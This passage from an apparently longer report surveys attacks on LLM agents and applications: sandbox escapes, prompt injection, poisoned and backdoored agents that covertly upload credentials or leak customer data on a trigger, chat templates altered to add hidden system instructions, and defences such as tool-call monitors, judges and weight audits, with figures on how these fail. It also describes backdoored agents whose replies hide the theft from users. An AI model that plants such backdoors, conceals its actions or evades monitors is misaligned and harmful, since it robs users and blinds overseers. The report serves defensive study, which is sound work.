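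CrewAI, another framework, had a code tool whose sandbox could weaken without the operator noticing. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains that the tool normally used Docker, but if Docker was unavailable, it switched to a weaker sandbox that code could escape. CrewAI pointed out that its documentation mentioned the switch, but conceded that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. It first planned to extend a blocklist, but by May 2026 it had removed the tool, and it now advises developers to use an external sandbox.

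The published cases are part of a larger group. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 flaws in systems built around language models, to test whether models can repair them.

### The same flaws with a poisoned model

An application that executes generated code executes M(x), ignoring the parser, where M is the clean model and x the input, as before. The attackers in Liu and colleagues' study controlled x and had to find an input that made M write something harmful. An attacker who supplies a poisoned model M′ does not need to control x. The victim only has to make an ordinary request that happens to contain the trigger, and the interpreter executes the harmful M′(x) just as it would execute harmful output from M.

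A poisoned model removes several obstacles for an attacker. A stranger can't type a hostile prompt into an analysis tool that a company uses only internally, but the company may itself install a poisoned model in it. Restrictions on what users can ask, which protected three of the 51 applications, would not help because the user's request is legitimate.

With an unpoisoned model, exploiting 11 of the 17 flaws that involve model output also required an extra technique to get the hostile request past the model's safety training or the framework's instructions. PandasAI, for instance, wrapped each question in a long description of the task, and the attacker's short request tended to get lost in it. Liu and colleagues observe that this wrapping protected the framework unintentionally. The wrapping would probably do little against a poisoned model, because its training could have included prompts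 in the same form.

Sandboxes and permissions are still obstacles. In three of the 17 cases, the code itself also had to evade a sandbox or filter, and a poisoned model's code would have to do the same. The victim also has to be running the poisoned model. Liu and colleagues mention that most of the applications kept a key for OpenAI's hosted models on their servers, and a poisoned download would not have reached an application that relied on those models. But a framework can usually work with a local model, and Microsoft used a local model to demonstrate the hotel flaw.

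Liu and colleagues tested these flaws with hostile prompts rather than poisoned models, as did Microsoft, and the CERT/CC advisories also describe prompt injection. It seems safe to infer from how the software works that a poisoned model would reach the same point of execution. But this inference gives no success rate, because the model has to produce the harmful output in the exact form that the parser and the tool accept. The closest experiments are those of Fogel and colleagues on altered templates and of Pallakonda and colleagues on poisoned agents.

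Not all official advice protects against a poisoned model. CERT/CC tells users of MS-Agent to deploy it only where incoming content is trusted or checked, which helps only against prompt injection. Its advice to isolate the agent and limit its permissions works against both. Microsoft tells developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled. This rule also covers both, although Microsoft wrote it with hostile prompts in mind.

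### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough defence is not to execute the model's raw output at all. For the question about the table, the developer could offer fixed functions for counting, adding and filtering, and let the model choose one and fill in the column name. The application would then check that name against the table's columns. This works well when the developer knows in advance what people will ask, but it is a poor fit for an open-ended analysis tool, which is useful mainly because it can write programs the developer didn't anticipate.

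A compromise is to check generated code before running it. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents a set of protections for agents, mentions a tool that tests whether generated database queries comply with an access policy. Its own CodeShield component searches code in eight languages for known insecure patterns. Such checks add little overhead, but they are mostly blocklists and can miss flaws that aren't on the list, as CodeShield missed those that Tran and colleagues planted in generated code. They will also struggle to catch code that is normal in itself but that nobody asked for, such as a line that deletes a folder.

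Narrow permissions limit the damage if bad code runs. An application that answers questions about a table needs to read that table, but it rarely needs to change its own program files and hardly ever needs administrator rights. Liu and colleagues obtained administrator rights on four applications. Two were already running with those rights, and the other two had permissions set wrongly. Correcting this would have taken almost no effort. Finer limits take more work, because the developer has to find out what each tool needs and will get complaints from users whose requests fail when a needed permission is missing.

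Permissions can't protect whatever the application legitimately uses. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a mathematics website on which generated code encrypts a connected database or returns its contents to the attacker. If the application needs to write to that database, malicious code running under the application's account can write to it too. The developer can give the code a temporary copy of the database, which takes extra storage and time.

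A sandbox runs the model's code in an environment that contains little of value. Liu and colleagues found that running every piece of code in a separate container made AutoGPT considerably less efficient, and other researchers had earlier found a way out of the container. Liu and colleagues also warn that sandboxes can be too bulky for a small application, and that strict ones can stop legitimate code from working.

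The two closed applications that protected their code execution instead ran the generated code in the user's browser through Pyodide, a version of Python built for browsers. This removes the danger to the server. But Pyodide supports only some of the add-on libraries that generated code tends to use, and the first visit can be very slow because the browser may have to download a whole Python interpreter. If the model is poisoned, the harmful code also runs on the user's machine. The browser confines it, but it can presumably still read the data that the user uploaded.

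Cloud services that run generated code for other applications avoid some of these problems, and CrewAI now recommends them. However, they cost money and require sending data to another company, which is one of the main things people try to avoid by running an open-weight model locally. The Semantic Kernel case also shows that the connection between a sandbox and the machine it protects can be a weakness, because any path that carries legitimate data in or out can also carry malicious data.

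When a sandbox fails, the application has to stop or continue without it, as CrewAI's tool did. Stopping is safer, but then a fault in Docker takes the whole service down, which an operator with paying customers may not want.

Limiting outbound traffic addresses the last condition for harm, that the effect gets out of the server. Liu and colleagues got their code to run in 16 applications, and in 14 of them they gained lasting control by making the server connect to their own machine and accept commands from it. A firewall that let the server contact only a short list of approved addresses should have stopped this. It would also stop the simplest ways of stealing data, but not destruction on the server itself.

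The list of approved addresses is awkward to maintain for an agent that searches the web or downloads software packages, because the addresses it will need aren't known in advance. An approved service that accepts uploads can also receive stolen data. The rules also have to cover the internal network. One of the CrewAI flaws let an agent's search tools fetch content from internal services that outsiders couldn't reach, and CrewAI's fix blocks private addresses by default.

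### Asking a person first

Many agents ask their user to approve an action before carrying it out. The user may know whether they wanted the action, which no filter can determine. But reviewing requests takes time and attention, and an agent that stops to ask every minute is much less useful.

Users who are asked to approve a tool call can judge it only by what they see. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined seven applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools. Two of them, Claude Desktop and Cline, displayed every argument of a tool call in the approval window, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. In one of the researchers' attacks, stolen credentials were in the part that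 a user would see only after scrolling.

The seven applications handled the attacks differently even though all but one used the same model, which supports the claim that the choice of application matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues conclude that it matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment doesn't support that comparison because they hardly varied the model.

Habit is the other weakness. Someone who uses an agent all day may see hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose one in a thousand is malicious and reading a request properly takes 15 seconds. The user would then spend just over four hours reading for each malicious request caught, mostly with no sign that the effort was worthwhile. Approving the other 999 requests without reading them would have the same result. This helps explain the drift towards automatic approval that Pallakonda and colleagues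 describe. If a poisoned model's trigger is rare, users have plenty of time to form the habit before a malicious request appears.

Huang and colleagues call this approval fatigue and assume it in their threat model. They didn't measure how quickly people stop reading the requests or how many malicious ones they would approve.

Approval probably works better if an application allows harmless actions, such as reading a file in the project folder, and asks only about those that are hard to undo or that send data elsewhere. With fewer requests, users can give each one more attention. The approval window should show the full command the software will execute and its destination instead of relying on the model's description, because a poisoned model can describe a malicious command as harmless.

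## Agents trained to make hidden tool calls

Researchers have been building poisoned agents since at least 2024, when, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Wang and colleagues published BadAgent. They fine-tuned agents (trained existing models further on new examples) to make harmful tool calls whenever a chosen string, or trigger, appeared in the user's request or in something the agent read while working. The same year, Yang and colleagues studied triggers in the request, in the agent's observations and in its own reasoning. They showed that an attacker can change the steps an agent takes without changing its final answer.

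Later attacks aim to steal data. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained an agent to look up what it has stored about its user and send this to the attacker's server in calls disguised as ordinary searches. The server's answers can steer the conversation towards further disclosures. This makes the leak worse over time, but the attacker has to keep the server running.

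### SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues wanted an agent that does its job well but, from a chosen year onwards, steals credentials without ever telling its user. They started with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had other language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software jobs by sending commands to the operating system.

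The researchers made two copies of each conversation. In the clean copy, the system prompt gave an earlier year, and the assistant made only the calls that the job required. In the poisoned copy, the system prompt gave the chosen year, and the assistant made one extra call, identical in every conversation, which uploaded the machine's environment variables to outside storage. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. The rest of the conversation, including the assistant's later replies to the user, was the same in both copies.

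The researchers used about a third of the conversations for training and kept the rest for testing. As a control, they also trained each model on the clean copies alone, to separate the effects of the poison from those of ordinary fine-tuning. They made three poisoned versions of each model size: one trained only on the example conversations, and two that also had reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and training favours the high-scoring ones.

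The table gives results for 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without, when the software always picks the model's most probable next word.

| Model | Correct call, no trigger | Hidden call, trigger | Hidden call, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, control | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, poisoned (three versions) | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 8B, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
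| 8B, control | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, poisoned (three versions) | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% |

The poisoned models are much better at the job than Alibaba's originals, so someone choosing on merit would choose a poisoned one. The control is about as good, so the improvement comes from fine-tuning, and an honest model could be just as attractive. On 18 general benchmarks, the poisoned 8B models' average stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. The poisoned 4B models lost about 6 points, but the control lost 7, so users couldn't detect the poison from that drop either.

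The hidden call can give the attack away if the model makes it without the trigger, and the last column of the table shows how often this happened. In the worst version for the attacker, it happened on 0.6% of requests that lacked the trigger. If each of 200 test requests had that chance, the probability of seeing at least one hidden call would be 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%. But this only helps a tester who reads the tool calls. In 95% to 97% of triggered cases, the model made the hidden call along with the one the user wanted, so it would be easy to overlook among legitimate commands.

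Pallakonda and colleagues did not attack a real system, and the storage address did not exist. They tested two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one payload.

### Why the agent's reply is no evidence

An agent's tool calls go to the software that executes them, and its reply goes to the user, who will naturally read it as a report of what happened. The reply is usually accurate, but the model predicts it from the conversation so far, rather than the software compiling it from a record of executed commands. Training can therefore change what the model reports.

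The original Qwen models mentioned the upload in over 90% of their replies when given a conversation in which it had already taken place. The poisoned models never mentioned it when the software picked the most probable words, and did so in less than 0.4% of replies when it picked words more randomly.

The replies in the poisoned examples came from the clean copies of those examples, which contained no upload to mention. The models learned to follow such a call with a reply about the user's task, so nobody had to train them to lie.

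An earlier paper by the same team, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), argued that models trained only on examples often reveal the attack in their output. The team therefore added reinforcement learning that gave no reward for outputs containing telltale words. Their measurements hardly supported this argument. When the models always chose the most probable word, neither kind ever mentioned the attack, and across all settings the rates were 0.23% without reinforcement learning and 0.16% with it. In the SilentCall experiments, reinforcement learning made the attack neither more reliable nor noticeably more silent at normal settings. The team's revised conclusion, that ordinary fine-tuning is enough, is worse for defenders because fine-tuning is simpler and much more widely understood.

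To find replies that mentioned the call, the researchers searched for the payload's distinctive text and checked the matches by hand. This method could miss a vague remark, such as one about having backed up some settings, and wrongly count the reply as not mentioning the call. A user who read such a remark would still be unlikely to suspect theft.

Better evidence comes from a log that the agent's software writes as it executes each call. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it, since an agent with broad file permissions could otherwise delete entries.

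### How many poisoned examples it takes

The minimum number of poisoned examples matters most when an attacker taints another developer's data and may be able to insert only a few. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model made the hidden call on at least 90% of triggered requests, and 63 runs met that threshold.

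No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however few clean examples there were, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data predicted success much less well: 22 of 48 runs succeeded when it was between 25% and 35%, but only 6 of 17 did when it was between 35% and 45%.

The random starting point of training also affected the success rate, which ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four otherwise identical runs. Training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, was almost the same in all four, so a developer who unknowingly trains on tainted data cannot detect the problem from it.

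The clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but they made the model less likely to make the hidden call when the trigger was absent. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful runs produced a model that made the call on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With the smallest set of clean examples, the median model made the call on 94% of untriggered requests, which anyone monitoring its commands would notice almost at once.

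Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had already found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They studied pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text, with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. According to Pallakonda and colleagues' summary, about 250 poisoned documents were enough across these sizes to plant a backdoor that disrupts the model's output.

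A document isn't the same unit as a conversation, and disrupting a model's output is simpler than adding an exact command to otherwise correct work, so the two studies don't show that an agent is three times as hard to poison. Both studies found the same pattern, but Souly and colleagues have the stronger evidence for it. Their training data grew more than fortyfold, from 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), while the clean data in the SilentCall runs varied only fourfold.

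If the pattern holds more widely, a low percentage of training examples from strangers is misleadingly reassuring. In a set of a million examples, 0.1% is still 1,000 examples.

### Three ways to poison someone else's agent

The threshold of 750 doesn't hold in every setting either. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a customer-service agent on about 4,000 recorded sessions. With 100 poisoned sessions, the agent leaked the customer's data in 97% of test tasks. With 80 it did so in 1%, and with 40 it never did. An agent that browses the web needed more poisoned samples. The smallest number that had any effect was 225, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

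These agents had a legitimate tool for contacting other services, and the backdoor made them use it to send confidential information to the attacker's server. The trigger was a piece of text, either in a tool's output or in a part of a web page that software reads but people don't see. The attack is not fully offline, because the attacker has to get this text in front of the agent.

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways for the poison to enter:

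1. **Training data.** The attacker offers recordings of agents at work, some of them poisoned, and a developer includes them in training.
2. **Base model.** The attacker publishes a poisoned model, and a developer trains it further on clean data of their own.
3. **Environment.** The attacker plants instructions on a web page or in a tool's output. A developer sends out a large "teacher" model to collect recordings, the teacher obeys the instructions, and a smaller "student" model learns from the result.

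The environment route is the newest of these and requires the least access, since the attacker never touches the developer's data or weights. It starts with a prompt injection on a page, but the effect persists after the page is gone because the developer trains the behaviour into another model.

The researchers used the same planted text as the trigger when testing the student, so the result could have been just prompt injection. To check, they tried the text on models that hadn't had the poisoned training. The customer-service model obeyed it in 17% of tasks and the web model in 41%, compared with 100% and about 92% after the training. The models were already vulnerable, especially on the web, but the training made them far more so.

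The abstract gives a success rate of over 80% for leaking confidential information, which describes the main results but not every model. When 5% of the recordings were poisoned, a customer-service model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in only 47% of tasks. Larger size gave no protection in this test, as models from the same family with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in more than 99% of tasks.

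### Safeguards that missed the leak

A developer might screen the recordings before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models built to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the malicious actions in the directly poisoned recordings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged 52% of harmless customer-service material because it reacted to the addresses and card details that such work involves.

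Screening worked better when the recordings contained the planted instructions themselves. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any harmless ones. The researchers point out that more than 370 poisoned samples would remain, above the 225 that had some effect in their earlier test. This argument is somewhat weak, since 225 was only the point at which the success rate rose above zero. Their case is stronger for the customer-service agent, where the strictest filter would leave 158 poisoned recordings and 100 had been enough for near-certain success.

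Two guardrails that inspect the agent while it works, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, also gave little protection. Watch the Weights, which checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning moved a model's weights, detected every malicious case. But it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, so it barely distinguished malicious cases from harmless ones.

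General-purpose models acting as judges had mixed results. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on the customer-service tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. The larger GPT-5 caught 29% of malicious actions on the web tasks and 23% on the customer-service tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to context, because sending data to another service is normal for a customer-service agent and only the customer's request shows whether it was wanted. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 did so much worse than GPT-5 mini on the web tasks.

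### Removing a backdoor by further training

In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, adapting a poisoned agent to new work did not remove its backdoor. After training on up to 5,000 clean samples, the customer-service agents still leaked data in over 90% of tasks. The web agents leaked data in 100% of tasks, even though their clean samples came from the same collection the researchers had earlier poisoned.

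However, an unusually large share of these agents' original training data was poisoned, half for the customer-service agents and a quarter for the web agents. Poisoning 2.5% had been enough to install a customer-service backdoor, and a backdoor installed with less poisoned data might fade sooner.

Training designed to remove backdoors works better, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender first teaches the suspect model another backdoor, with a trigger the defender has chosen, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The hope is that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

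In 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived, either unchanged or weakened. In some models, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action instead, which is a good reason for the defender to choose a harmless action. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, and in those cases the original attack never persisted.

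The later training removed almost all the surviving attacks. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results for this stage, the original attack's success rate ended below 5%. Teaching the model simply to finish the user's task worked better (21 of 22 runs) than teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

Planting the known backdoor worked less well in models that contained two to four backdoors, erasing only about 36% of the originals. The complete procedure still cleared 19 of 21 in a follow-up test.

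Every experiment used Qwen3-8B in the same simulated working environment. The planted backdoors also made the model output a message saying it had detected the trigger. This allowed Huang and colleagues to measure recognition separately from the harmful action, but a backdoor without such a message, like SilentCall's, might respond differently to treatment. They also found traces of the trigger in a treated model's internal activity, even though the behaviour had stopped. It is unclear whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

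A defender's hardest problem is knowing whether the treatment worked. Huang and colleagues could check because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A company with a suspect model can follow the same procedure, but it can't test whether the model still responds to a trigger the company doesn't know.

### Four tests for a hidden call

Detection may be more practical than removal. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four methods on their own poisoned agents.

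| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's calls and conversations | Caught every copy of the hidden call and flagged 1.73% of harmless ones |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights | Hidden call on 2–4% of untriggered requests, and never in the control |
| Auditing the weights | The original model and a clean model trained in the same way | Poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the control's |
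| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The monitor works in two stages. A small classifier rates each call safe, warning or critical before it runs. Critical calls go to a language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every hidden call within about 4 milliseconds but flagged 16.35% of harmless ones. Some of these flags were plain mistakes, such as those on commands that only read information. Others were on actions that are risky unless the user asked for them, such as changing permissions on shared files, so the judge needs to see the conversation. Adding the judge reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73%.

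The test covered 10,007 calls, of which 6,826 were harmless and varied. The other 3,181 were the same malicious command in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor could recognise one command in different contexts, and Pallakonda and colleagues claim no more than that. It is encouraging that the classifier had not seen the command in training, but a command that uploads a machine's credentials to an outside address looks suspicious even without context. By contrast, the leaks that got past Boisvert and colleagues' guardrails went through a tool the agent was supposed to use.

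A smaller judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, approved two of the thefts that the classifier had flagged. Both times the user was asking about credentials for a cloud service, so the theft resembled the task. In one case the judge falsely wrote that the command involved no credentials or outside destinations. The recommended judge, with 2 billion parameters, once blocked a call correctly but gave a reason that did not apply to that call. Operators should therefore check a judge's explanations as well as the agent's.

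High-temperature sampling can expose the backdoor because its trigger condition is imperfect. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and the temperature setting controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of 2.0, well above normal use, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2% to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger. The control never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 150 independent requests would have about a 95% chance of producing the call at least once, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

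The researchers knew what to search for, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would need another way to recognise a malicious call. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their classifier, which they have not tested on other payloads. A signal of 2% to 4% would be hard to see if the detector flagged a similar or larger share of harmless calls.

Larger tests also reversed the team's earlier finding about when a backdoored model makes accidental tool calls. In the *Sleeper Cell* experiments, these calls clustered at low temperatures, peaking at 2.2%. That test set had only about 100 conversations, so the peak represents about two of them.

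The weight audit measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights. For each block of weights, write F(w) for the share of weights no larger than w. The distance between a suspect model and the original is the largest gap between their shares:

D = max over w of |F_suspect(w) − F_original(w)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest distance between two cumulative distributions. Fine-tuning always shifts a model somewhat, so the auditor compares the suspect model with a clean one trained in the same way. For the 4B models, the largest distance was 0.0067 with poison and 0.0030 without. For the 8B models, it was 0.0410 with poison and 0.0280 without.

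Part of the difference arose because the poisoned models had more examples and so trained for longer. When the researchers compared the 8B models after equal amounts of training, the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.25, below their suggested warning level of 1.3. They had only one clean model of each size, so they can't say how much the distance varies between honest training runs. The audit also requires the auditor to know how the publisher trained the model, and a malicious publisher can lie about that. Model hubs could still use the audit where they can verify the training method.

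The benchmarks' failure overturned another claim from *Sleeper Cell*, which had proposed drops in TruthfulQA scores as a sign of tampering. Its poisoned model had fallen from 0.81 to 0.57 on that test, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, but the experiment had no clean control. When the team later added one, the 8B control scored 55.3% and the version poisoned through examples alone scored 55.6%, compared with 67.0% for the original model, so fine-tuning had caused the drop. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the controls.

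Ordinary benchmarks don't include the trigger, so Pallakonda and colleagues want models to be tested with varied contexts, available tools and temperatures, and judged by their actions. Testers could check for a date trigger simply by running the agent in an isolated environment with future dates in its system prompt. Other triggers are harder to guess, and no test can try every condition.

### What a 1.73% false-positive rate means in use

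Nearly a third of the calls in the monitor's test were malicious. In ordinary use, malicious calls should be extremely rare, and this changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(malicious | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In the test, the monitor raised 3,181 correct alarms and about 118 false ones, so 96% of its alarms were correct. Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 harmless calls and one malicious one. The monitor catches the malicious call but also flags about 1,730 harmless ones, so only 1 in 1,731 alarms, or 0.06%, is correct. Checking every alarm would take 29 hours at a minute each. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%.

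A commercial judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, reduced the false-positive rate to 0.67% in the same test. That would still mean 670 false alarms, and the organisation would have to send its agents' conversations to another company.

These totals probably overstate the burden. False alarms tend to repeat (the classifier's 1,116 mistakes involved only 544 different commands), so an administrator could approve a common harmless command once for a particular job. The monitor would also run faster than in the test, where it added an average of 520 milliseconds per call because 43% of calls went to the judge. If nearly all calls were harmless, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

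An agent like SilentCall's would also make the same malicious call on almost every request once its trigger date arrived, so the repeated alarms about uploads to one unfamiliar address would stand out. But the first upload would already have taken the credentials, so the monitor has to block suspicious calls, not just report them. If an agent made 1,000 harmless calls a day, the monitor would block about 17 of them, and users would want a quick way to let those through. If they start approving blocked calls out of habit, they may approve a malicious one too, as with any other approval window.

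## Altered chat templates that add hidden instructions

Pallakonda and colleagues had to train their agents to make hidden calls. An attacker who alters the chat template needs no training and leaves the weights as the developer released them, so scanning the weights won't reveal the attack. Fogel and colleagues, who work for Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research company, have tested this attack in detail. Pillar sells AI security, and *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), an earlier account of the attack, ends by saying that Pillar's own platform detects files with altered templates.

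### How added text gets its authority

Suppose a shop runs an assistant whose system prompt limits it to questions about orders, and a customer asks for a refund. The application sends both messages to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. Before each reply, the engine uses the template to turn the whole conversation into a single text, with markers showing the role attached to each message. The model receives only this text and must rely mainly on the markers to distinguish the shop's messages from the customer's. Developers train models to give system text priority over user text, because otherwise any customer could cancel the shop's rules. If the template also adds a few sentences in the system position, the model can't distinguish them from the shop's own instructions.

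Fogel and colleagues' altered templates do this only when the trigger appears. Write T for the original template, T′ for the altered one and m for the conversation:

- T′(m) = the hidden instruction, as system text, followed by T(m), when the latest user message contains the trigger
- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The second line is an exact equality, whereas a backdoor in the weights only approximates the clean model's behaviour. SilentCall's agents occasionally made their hidden call without the trigger, and high-temperature sampling exposed them. The same test would not expose an altered template, because without the trigger the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template.

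The first line guarantees that the hidden instruction reaches the model, but not that the model obeys it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, looked at how much the position matters. They hid an instruction to give any text containing the trigger a particular label, and tried it in the system prompt and in the user's message. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the system prompt worked better on all five of their classification tasks. Even there, success ranged from 100% when the model was sorting text messages into spam and legitimate ones to 36% when it was sorting product reviews into six categories. (Chance alone would give 50% and 17%.)

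### Four conditions and eighteen models

A drop in accuracy after the trigger could have an innocent cause, such as the trigger phrase itself confusing the model. Fogel and colleagues therefore tested each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. These are the shares of 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly:

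| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Altered template | 95.8% | 7.2% |

The trigger phrase alone cost one percentage point. With the altered template it cost 88.6, so the backdoor accounts for the other 87.6.

The experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 0.896 with the original template and no trigger to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. With both, results ranged from one correct answer out of 500 for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% correct for Qwen3-4B.

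Fogel and colleagues call the errors subtle. Few readers would notice one model's claim that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he wanted him to become a priest. But their examples also include Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. All of these errors count equally in the accuracy score, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be fooled.

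In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to add a link to a placeholder for the attacker's address. A visible link appeared in about 90% of triggered replies on average, a link hidden in a comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. None of these links appeared without the trigger. The abstract gives success rates above 80%, but only the first two forms reached that level.

All 18 rates for the encoded link are multiples of 20%, although each supposedly comes from 100 separate prompts. Independent trials would almost never produce that pattern. The prompts may have been so similar that they amounted to about five different ones, in which case the paper's confidence intervals for this test are much too narrow. The rates for the concealed link are all multiples of 5%, which raises the same doubt to a lesser degree.

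Three of the 18 models also ran on four inference engines. Accuracy with the backdoor triggered stayed between 2% and 10% on all four engines, as expected, because every engine has to execute the template to build the prompt. Changing engines therefore doesn't protect against the backdoor unless the new engine uses a different template.

Larger models usually followed the hidden instructions more often. Among the Llama models, the visible link appeared in 39% of triggered replies at 1 billion parameters, 64% at 3 billion, 85% at 8 billion and 100% at 70 billion. Fogel and colleagues argue that the better a model follows instructions, the more reliably an attacker can exploit it this way, though they concede they have shown only a correlation. Wang and colleagues found something similar with commercial models. They couldn't alter those models' templates, so they put the instruction directly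 into the system prompt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it on 99.8% of the product reviews.

If this is right, the problem will get worse as models get better at following instructions. Improving how well they refuse harmful requests might help, but mostly against payloads that look harmful. An operator could have good reasons for wanting a certain link in every reply, so a model that refused all such instructions would be of little use to honest operators.

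### Agents with an altered template

Fogel and colleagues next gave three of the models tools and ran them on two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates work in banking, travel and office software, and pairs each user's task with one an attacker wants done. Agent Security Bench (ASB) measures whether an agent can be steered into using a tool the attacker planted. All figures in the table are for the altered template.

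| Model | AgentDojo: attack succeeded, trigger | AgentDojo: user's task done, no trigger | AgentDojo: user's task done, trigger | ASB: attack succeeded, no trigger | ASB: attack succeeded, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 31.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 51.1% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 50.8% | 42.7% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Without the trigger, the agents carried out the attacker's goal in at most 0.8% of AgentDojo cases. The attack clearly works on agents, but Mistral-8B is the only model on which it works "reliably", the paper's word, across both benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B used the planted tool fairly often even with the original template, and the backdoor roughly doubled that rate.

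The attack also made the agents worse at their users' tasks. Mistral-8B completed about half as many once the trigger appeared. SilentCall's agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's, but many of the agents in this attack completed only one of the two. A user whose task fails has a reason to investigate.

Differences of a few points in the table mean little. Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce identical prompts, yet the agents' overall completion rates differed by up to 7.4 points between the two templates. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs.

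### Why Qwen3-8B scored lower

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. Fogel and colleagues examined the AgentDojo cases where the attack failed. In about 46% of them, the model reasoned about the user's task and passed over the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In 15%, it tried to carry out the attack but got the attacker's account number wrong by writing too many copies of a repeated digit. The model rarely refused outright. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low score is an accident of how the model works and "not a safety property".

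This is convincing for the last two causes, which have nothing to do with caution and would disappear with a longer allowance or a different account number. If all those failures had been successes, the rate would have risen from 19% to about 54%, close to Mistral-8B's.

The 46% is harder to dismiss. In these cases, which make up 37% of all triggered cases, the model did what its user wanted. Whether that counts as safety depends partly on how the word is defined. This behavior protected the user, although an attacker might overcome it with a better instruction. Qwen3-8B is susceptible to hidden system text, since it added the visible link in every triggered reply.

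The models' results are also hard to compare because Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B received an instruction with the details of the tool call already filled in, and Qwen3-8B did not. Fogel and colleagues expect that giving Qwen3-8B the filled-in instruction would close much of the gap, but they don't report trying it. Qwen3-8B also had the lowest score on ASB, where a mistyped account number can't be the reason. Testing it with the same instruction as the others, with its reasoning switched on and off, would resolve most of the uncertainty about why it scored lower.

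In every transcript where the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hidden instruction and gave it priority. Software that checks the reasoning before the tool call runs could catch this, at least until an attacker adds an instruction not to mention it.

### Two demonstrations

The benchmarks are simulations, so Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack in two popular agent programs, without modifying either.

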